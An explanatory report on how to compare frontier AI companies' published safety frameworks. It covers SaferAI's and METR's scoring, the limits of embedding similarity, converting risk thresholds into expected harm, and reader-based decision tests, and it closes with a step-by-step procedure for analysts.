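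The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions, which count equally. Anthropic, for example, scored 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 percent for analysing and evaluating them, 41 percent for treating them and 49 percent for governance. These average 34 percent, the highest overall score. Cohere had the lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

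SaferAI also calculated that an imaginary company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, 20 points more than any real company. This gap suggests that the real companies have different strengths. Suppose two companies each score 80 percent on one of two equally important criteria and zero on the other, so both average 40 percent. A company that copied the best of both would score 40 percent if they were strong on the same criterion, but 80 percent if they were strong on different ones. Some of the gap may be noise, though, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores that the graders set too generously.

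The detailed results support this. Amazon scored 74 percent for security measures, while xAI and Naver scored zero. Naver, which scored only 10 percent overall, tied with OpenAI for the best score on board-level risk committees. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best policy came from a company outside the five SaferAI considered the leading developers.

The scores for defining a risk tolerance were among the worst. Meta did best with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented a process for setting one. xAI did give figures for the severity of misuse, namely more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. But it didn't say what probability of such an event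 it would tolerate, and it set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

SaferAI scored discretionary language, such as "we may consider", lower than firm commitments, reasoning that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger appears. No company scored above 50 percent on halting development when safeguards prove insufficient, and the four that reached 50 percent had different weaknesses. Meta clearly committed to stopping, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta's firm promise, which rarely applies, got the same grade as xAI's hedged one, which might apply more often. A grade preserves more information than a tick, but it still can't show which kind of weakness a policy has.

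SaferAI acknowledged that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. It also acknowledged the limits of its method, the most important of which is that it graded documents rather than conduct. A careful company with a short policy will score worse than one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

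The researchers also gave credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A company could earn a high score for a clearly defined threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous. The researchers also had to use judgment, particularly about whether a passage deserved 25 or 50 percent. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's policy, which came third.

The choice of evidence can change the ranking too. AI Lab Watch, another assessment, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI gave them 20 and 21 percent. SaferAI attributed the difference to its focus on written commitments, whereas other assessors also consider evidence such as published safety research.

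### Twelve policies, two impressions

The next table adds up each company's ticks and puts the total beside its grade.

| Company | Elements METR found, out of 9 | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
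| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two methods rank the companies in roughly the same order but suggest very different amounts of overlap between their policies. By METR's count, six of the policies are identical. By SaferAI's grades, Anthropic's policy scores nearly twice as high as Microsoft's, and Microsoft's scores only slightly higher than NVIDIA's, which has four fewer elements. Both results are reasonable, because METR recorded whether a policy covers a subject, while SaferAI compared the policy with what a regulator might expect of an airline or a nuclear plant.

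The two methods' results conflict more directly on halting development. xAI is among SaferAI's top four but not among the eight companies that got METR's tick. Five of those eight (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) scored 25 percent or less with SaferAI. Even a yes-or-no count like METR's involves interpretation. xAI probably missed the tick because its promise was about shutting down a system, which METR may have treated as a condition for halting deployment, an element it did credit to xAI.

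SaferAI's grades measure how far each policy is from SaferAI's standard, not from the other policies, so low scores don't prove that the companies disagree. Two companies that promise only to keep risk "acceptable" will both score close to zero on risk tolerance, but they may have exactly the same limit in mind.

Similar scores don't prove agreement either. OpenAI and xAI were only three points apart on risk tolerance. But OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, while xAI's figure was a hundred deaths. The quotations that SaferAI published with its scores are better evidence about convergence than the scores themselves.

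### Computing similarity

A computer can compare far more text than a person can, usually using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a piece of text, and texts on similar subjects tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two lists are. It is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

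Suppose a model represented each sentence with only three numbers, for how much it concerns pausing, how much it concerns safeguards, and how firm it is. "We will pause if our safeguards fail" might be (8, 6, 1), and "We may pause if our safeguards fail" might be (8, 6, −1). The cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers, 64 + 36 − 1 = 99, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. Each length is √101, so the similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Identical sentences would score 1. Making the promise optional hardly changes the score because the sentences still share a topic. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which seldom have such clear meanings, but the same thing happens.

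In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) tested the problem on legal text, using 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each edit changed the legal meaning, for example by replacing the French for "must" with the French for "may". On a scale where identical sentences score 1, four embedding models gave the edited sentences average scores of 0.97 to 0.98, while unrelated sentences scored about 0.3. These averages cover every kind of edit, including swapped parties and amounts multiplied by ten. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences saying that funding "may" or "may very well" be available scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

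Other tools did better in Baral's test. Entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored identical sentences at 0.78 on average and edited ones at 0.27. They may have had an advantage because developers often train them on this kind of contrast. Baral also asked a general-purpose language model to rate, out of ten, how much legal meaning survived. It gave an average of 4.7 when "must" became "may" but 8.0 when "may" became "must". A chatbot asked to compare two safety policies might therefore report the promises a company loosened but miss the ones it tightened.

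Similarity scores for whole policies are also hard to interpret because they tend to cluster. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) compared 91 documents, mostly American laws and government policies, with descriptions of 31 policy aims. Most scores were between 40 and 65 out of 100. The AI section of a US defence bill scored 60 on national security, as expected, but also 49 on antitrust. Carvão and colleagues think this is partly because one law can serve several aims and partly because embedding models compress scores into a narrow range. They also warn that the scores indicate whether a topic is present, not whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts it.

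A score in the middle of the range therefore means little without a comparison. In *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, Manikonda and Outlaw (2026) compared the AI policies of eight business schools with those of their own universities and found scores from 0.59 to 0.99, with an average of 0.77. But a business school might well score 0.75 against an unrelated university, in which case the average would be little evidence that schools align with their own universities in particular. For frontier safety policies, a useful comparison would be a pair of documents that an expert has judged to require different things. If that pair scores 0.9, a score of 0.9 for Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies is no evidence that they require the same things.

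Length can also distort the scores, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) indicates. This matters for safety policies because they vary so much in detail. Amazon's description of its security takes up nearly three pages, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

AI writing tools are the most awkward confounder when measuring a trend. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, two fields that often disagree about which dangers matter most, and calculated the average similarity between the two fields' papers for each year. A rise in that average could mean that the fields were coming to share concerns, or that researchers in both had started using the same chatbots to polish their abstracts.

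There is some evidence for the chatbot explanation. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the wording more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, the computer science papers that most resembled another paper showed the most signs of AI-assisted writing. The cause could run the other way, since researchers in crowded fields, where papers are alike anyway, may use AI more because they are in more of a hurry.

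Even a real increase in shared topics can leave a disagreement untouched. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields write about models with publicly available weights, but AI ethics papers mostly ask who is liable and accountable for them, whereas AI safety papers mostly ask how people could misuse them. In 95.4 percent of all the papers, they found little or no substantive engagement with the other field. (A language model did this classification, and the authors checked 272 of the papers themselves.)

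An analyst who found that company safety policies had grown more similar since 2023 would have the same difficulty, because the companies sell these writing tools and surely use them. A partial remedy would be to measure unrelated documents from the same companies, such as privacy policies, over the same period. If those had grown more similar by the same amount, a general change in style would be the more likely explanation.

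Similarity scores are more useful for deciding what to read. Carvão and colleagues describe a project in which researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University compared 1,804 AI bills to trace how legislators copied language from one another. A computer could search safety policies for close matches in the same way. A person would then need to check whether the passages had the same force and look for other evidence of borrowing.

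### Cheap checks

A keyword search can easily find many of the differences that embeddings miss. An analyst can look up how each policy defines its main terms, which verbs it uses for the company's promises, whom it names as decision-makers, and what numbers it contains. Comparing these details across versions of the same company's policy is often the most revealing check, because the author and subject stay the same. SaferAI did this for two companies that revised their policies while it was grading them, and found the following changes, among others.

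| Check | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Google DeepMind, version 2.0: mentions a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | Version 3.0: "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Verb | xAI, February 2025: "would" | August 2025: "may" |
| Decision-maker | Google DeepMind, version 2.0: three named councils | Version 3.0: "appropriate governance function" |
| Number | Google DeepMind, version 2.0: AI progress speeding up, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Version 3.0: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

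Anyone with both versions could have made this table in an afternoon. Embeddings would probably have missed most of what it shows, since the subjects stayed the same.

Verbs need the most care because a simple count can go wrong in several ways. Manikonda and Outlaw found that weak words such as "may" and "can" outnumbered strong ones such as "must" in 95 percent of 130 universities' AI policies, and concluded that most universities avoid assertive language. But "students may use AI for homework" gives clear permission, and in a frontier safety policy, "the model may help a novice" describes a danger. A better count would include only the verbs that describe what the company itself will do.

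AI writing tools can also distort this measurement. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that language models used words like "must", "should" and "have to" less often than human writers in all four collections it compared. In one set of student essays, the model used them 25 times per 10,000 words and the students 53 times. If "must" becomes rarer in a company's new policy, the company may have weakened its promises, or someone may have asked a chatbot to make the text read more smoothly. Only the first would show that the company had changed its mind, though readers are entitled to hold it to the new wording either way.

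Searching for "until" and "unless" also helps, since these words often show who bears the burden of proof, which a count of firm verbs would miss.

An analyst can easily check whether a framework names a person or body, but a named body may have little power. SaferAI gave OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group a score of 90 percent as an advisory committee, although the company's leaders can decide without it. The analyst should therefore also record whether each named person or body can block a release or only comment on it.

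How useful a number is for measuring convergence depends on what it controls. The easiest numbers to find are often dates and review periods, but two companies can both review their policies every year without agreeing about anything else. A pass mark for safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed, would be much more informative. No company scored above 10 percent on setting standards of that kind.

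A change between versions doesn't always mean a company became less careful. It may have learned that its old wording was unworkable, or changed only what it publishes. A published explanation helps outsiders tell these cases apart. SaferAI credited Anthropic with giving extensive reasons for dropping its general promise to pause, but found no clear justification for xAI's and Google DeepMind's changes.

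Google DeepMind's deletion of its number makes policies harder to compare. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research now requires a doubling of the rate of progress, the same figure that Google once gave as an example. Readers could have compared the two and argued about whether the baselines matched. Google now uses the word "substantially" instead, so they can't make that comparison until Google explains how much acceleration it means.

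## Testing convergence by common units and decisions

Readers can't tell from the words "double" and "substantially" alone whether two companies using them would act at different points. One way to find out is to convert each policy's wording into a shared quantity, such as dollars of expected harm per year. Another is to give people the same facts about a model, have them apply each policy, and compare their decisions.

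### Converting wording into expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try the conversion on the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For each danger, they want a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. A company could still set a stricter threshold of its own. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the shared quantity is expected harm:

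> expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The analyst calculates the harm from each kind of attack, once without AI and once with the model. The analyst subtracts the first result from the second to find the harm the model adds, then multiplies it by a number for how openly the company releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1. Publishing the weights counts as 2, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Limiting access to vetted customers counts as far less than 1.

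Here is an invented example, in which criminals use a model to help them commit a certain kind of fraud.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $40 million |
| With the model | 15,000 | 3% | $200,000 | $90 million |

The model adds $50 million in harm a year. If the company restricts access enough to lower the release multiplier to 0.2, the added harm falls to $10 million.

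Suppose one company accepts up to $20 million of added harm a year from a model and another accepts up to $5 million. Neither would release this model to everyone. With restricted access, the first company would release it, but the second would withhold it until it got the multiplier down to 0.1, since 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million. Both companies' policies might promise in identical sentences to keep risk "acceptable", so none of the textual checks would have found the difference.

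The result of the subtraction also depends on which attempts the model is assumed to help. The example assumes that it helps with all 15,000, including the 10,000 that would have happened anyway. In their own cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues count only the extra attempts, which in the example would give 5,000 × 3% × $200,000, or $30 million. The other $20 million comes from the help that existing criminals get. Counting only extra attempts, they estimate that a very capable model would add $19.2 billion a year in harm from phishing for passwords. The same inputs would give $35.2 billion if existing phishers benefited as much as new ones.

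### A figure for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the strategic compromise of a whole country. They then estimate how many more attacks there would be, and how often these would succeed, if criminals had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

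| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of property damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. To get below that threshold, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015). The figure for public access stays well above $1 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. The result for vetted customers is much less certain because it depends on how well the company keeps criminals from passing its identity checks.

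The proposed cyber threshold does not depend on these dollar figures. A model reaches its lowest level by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done this. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Under a common threshold, both models would have needed stronger safeguards, but only OpenAI had a cyber threshold for its model to cross.

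To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues count a model as having reached the level only if a statistical lower bound on its success rate is above zero. But the bound they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so one lucky run would still be enough. The lowest level is also of little use for assessing today's leading models, now that Astra breaks into a harder network in nearly every attempt. The researchers propose higher levels for finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets, but in less detail.

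### No figure for biology

For biological weapons, the method produces no number. Anterola and colleagues split an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack well and a 10 percent chance at each of three practical stages. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. A model that makes good planning certain doubles this to one in 1,000, but can't raise it further without helping at the practical stages. Simple multiplication can also understate the danger when there are several ways to get through a stage, because the chance of passing it is then higher than for any single route.

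There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks to compare such estimates with. No single test covers the whole process, is hard enough for current models, and has been validated outside one company. Anthropic's trials come closest. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as a comparison group, and those who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the factor of two Anthropic was watching for. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these changes could be noise.

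Anterola and colleagues say a threshold would need expert estimates of how much a model helps at the practical stages, with the uncertainty stated. The companies' wording on known weapons is already fairly similar, so better drafting would do little to produce a common threshold until someone collects that evidence. Some participants in the discussions summarised in OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* also warned against applying one standard to every danger when the evidence differs so much.

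### A rate of progress for automated research

AI that automates AI research doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead. They propose a threshold that a model reaches if it makes AI progress run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

The companies' thresholds can be compared by how much extra progress each one's wording implies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, and a year at double speed produces two years of progress, one more than usual. OpenAI's upper threshold is a fivefold increase for "several months". Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. The two thresholds therefore imply the same gain if "several" means three, Anthropic's doubling lasts a year, and both companies start from the same normal rate. Google's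 "substantially" is vague enough to cover the same gain.

To apply the threshold, they use a composite score from many AI benchmarks. In the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the score rose 16 points to 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Earlier Claude models had improved by 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of the fivefold threshold.

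This threshold captures only the minimum that all three companies' wording has in common. A company whose progress runs at four times the trend for six months would gain 18 months of extra progress, more than the 12 gained in three months at five times the trend. It still wouldn't reach the common threshold, because its speed never becomes fivefold. Anthropic's own threshold would probably apply much earlier, because a doubling is enough and Anthropic counts forecasts, which the common test excludes. The three companies may all agree that a fivefold speed-up is dangerous but could still act at very different times.

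### Who chose the numbers

The main weakness of the cyber result is that Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, as they acknowledge. The $500 billion total comes from other researchers, but they chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to it. They cite no source for the release multipliers. They used the simulated attack's estimate that a criminal would succeed in taking over a large company's network 60 percent of the time, although multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 8.4 percent.

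The total also depends surprisingly little on how good a model is at hacking. By their calculation, public access to a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. Nearly three-quarters of the Mythos figure comes from phishing, scams and other common crimes, and they use the same assumptions about those crimes for every model. They also leave out any help that AI gives defenders, who are probably best equipped against these crimes. If defenders stopped all of the added common crime, $18.25 billion of the Mythos figure would remain, still far above the $1 billion they use for comparison.

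But $1 billion is only one possible threshold. The law applies it to a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues add up a year of mostly small crimes, a difference they acknowledge. Their conclusion could change if they used a company's own definition instead. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so $67.9 billion would fall short. It is unclear whether OpenAI would use its figure this way, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises OpenAI for not explicitly linking that definition to its capability thresholds. Converting to dollars can therefore put two companies' models on the same scale, but it can't show how much harm a company would tolerate if the company never said.

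Critics can reasonably object that a figure like $67.9 billion looks far more exact than it is. A company that chose its own inputs could also get almost any answer it wanted. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which had 166 participants, most experts agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking. They also worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

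A range of estimates is sometimes enough to show that two companies would decide differently. In the fraud example, suppose nobody knows how often criminals would succeed with the model's help. With access restricted, the company that accepts $20 million should release the model if the success rate is below about 4.7 percent, and the company that accepts $5 million should release it only if the rate is below about 2.2 percent. An analyst who knows only that the rate is between 2.5 and 4.5 percent can't say with any confidence how much harm the model would do, but can be sure that the companies would make opposite decisions. The comparison can be more reliable than the estimates behind it because any error in the shared inputs affects both companies.

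In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that company thresholds usually lack a basis in specific threats. They suggest another way to handle uncertainty, modelling each threat as a Bayesian network. The network is a diagram of linked factors, such as how convincing a phishing message is and whether the victim clicks, with probabilities for how each factor affects the next. Analysts can update it as evidence comes in and see which factors matter most. Somebody still has to choose the initial probabilities, but critics can then dispute them one at a time. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended modelling risks systematically in words where there is too little evidence for numbers.

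### Giving readers the same facts

A decision test avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to estimate the true level of risk. The analyst writes a short description of a model and asks independent readers what a policy requires. A description might read:

> The model can guide a biology graduate through making a known weapon that could kill about 2,000 people. No public model can do this. Filters stop 95 percent of testers' attempts to get this help. The company wants to release the model to all its customers.

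The analyst then writes several versions, each with only one fact changed, so that any change in the verdict must be due to that fact. In one version, a rival has already released an equally capable model, and in another the death toll is lowered to 30. Each reader gets one policy, assigned at random, and chooses from a fixed list of verdicts, such as release, withhold or "the policy does not settle this". Readers also mark the sentence they relied on.

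Here are invented results for two policies with ten readers each. To keep the arithmetic simple, every reader chose either "release" or "withhold". The last three columns give the chance that two randomly chosen readers reached the same verdict.

| Change to the description | Withhold under policy A | Withhold under policy B | Two readers of A agree | Two readers of B agree | A reader of A agrees with a reader of B |
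|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A rival has released an equal model | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The weapon could kill only 30 people | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| Nobody has tested the filters | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 64% | 53% | 38% |

When a rival has released an equal model, readers of each policy agree among themselves but reach the opposite decision from readers of the other. This is divergence, probably because B has a moving baseline. When the weapon could kill only 30 people, readers of the same policy disagree about as often as readers of different policies. Both policies are vague about smaller attacks, and there is no evidence that they differ. This shouldn't count as agreement, because each company could do whatever it liked. With untested filters, both policies are somewhat vague, but they also seem to favor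 different decisions, because readers of different policies agree less often than readers of the same policy.

Ten readers is too few to be confident about a result like the last one. An overall score would also depend heavily on how many descriptions involved harmless models, so the analyst should report the result for each description separately.

### What similar tests have found

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested several frontier safety policies in this way. But researchers have tried parts of the method on other documents, and their results suggest what to expect.

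The closest example is Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They gave AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the full text of OpenAI's model spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and asked whether particular answers complied with it. Any two of these judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance. The three judges' Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principle. Zhang and colleagues tested only one document, so they could find vague wording in it but not differences between documents.

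In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of AI models apply written rules to 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations. The panel's verdicts became significantly more consistent when the researchers reworded ambiguous rules, and also when they told the panel which method of interpretation to use. An analyst could similarly reword an ambiguous sentence in a safety policy and offer the company the clearer version. If the company rejected the new wording without a good reason, that would be some evidence that it wanted the vagueness.

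Two studies of the EU's AI Act show how a test's design can limit what it reveals. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) put six imaginary AI systems through eight online questionnaires meant to tell companies what the law requires. The reports varied a lot in quality and were often too vague to act on. But each system fell under a different part of the law, from a banned emotion detector to a spam filter, so the study couldn't show which single fact would change a verdict. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of a large company who used an online tool to classify AI systems under the Act. Many had trouble with the legal definitions, and explanations and examples helped. But in the first phase, 11 people each classified a system from their own work, so that phase couldn't show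 whether two of them would classify the same system alike.

A reader can also judge the same case differently at different times. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 people rescored software flaws after nine months using the same standard, and 68 percent of them changed a severity rating. Some of the disagreement among a policy's readers will therefore come from the readers rather than the text. Giving readers a few of the same descriptions twice would show roughly how much.

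Readers can agree closely and still be wrong. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into three categories and reached a kappa of 0.69, which is fairly good agreement. But the raters had similar professional backgrounds, so they may have made the same mistakes. An analyst should recruit a mix of lawyers, risk managers and engineers.

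AI models cost much less to use as readers than people do, but they may be more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence that they are correct, because the models learned from much of the same data, but treats disagreement as a strong sign that something needs checking. AI readers are therefore best for finding descriptions that people should look at. A model may also interpret its own developer's policy more generously than a rival's, so it makes sense to use models from several companies.

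Finally, a company may not read its own policy the way outsiders do. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons if its threshold was taken at face value. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and did not count its new model as having crossed the threshold. Outsiders who applied the text carefully could have reached the opposite verdict. The decision test measures what the public can learn from a policy, which is what matters if outsiders are going to rely on it. To predict what the company will do, an analyst would also need verdicts from its staff.

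### A procedure for an analyst

An analyst who wants to compare two frontier safety policies could combine these methods as follows.

1. Choose a date and save the version of each policy in force on that day, with its footnotes and any separate compliance document.
2. Search both texts for every fact that could affect a decision, such as who gets the model's help, what rivals have released, how well the safeguards work and who can block a release.
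3. Where there is enough evidence, convert the thresholds into a common unit. Use the same inputs for both companies, give each input a source and a range, and check whether the comparison holds across the whole range. If a company hasn't stated its tolerance, leave it blank.
4. Write a description of a model close to both thresholds, and a version of it for each fact from step 2. Include a real case such as Astra, with the names removed, so that the verdicts can be compared with what the company did.
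5. Try the descriptions on AI models from several developers, and rewrite any that are confusing for reasons unrelated to the policies.
6. Recruit people with different professional backgrounds and assign each of them one policy at random. Ask them to judge a few of the descriptions again several weeks later.
7. For each description, compare agreement within each policy with agreement between the two. Record the result as agreement, divergence, vagueness or a mixture of the last two.
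8. Where the policies diverge, find out why by giving new readers the same definitions for both. If the divergence disappears, the companies were using words differently. If it remains, set both thresholds at the same level too. Any divergence that is still left comes from what the policies tell a company to do after a model crosses the line.
9. Send the descriptions to both companies and ask for their own verdicts. Publish everything, including any refusal to answer, and repeat the test when either company revises its policy.
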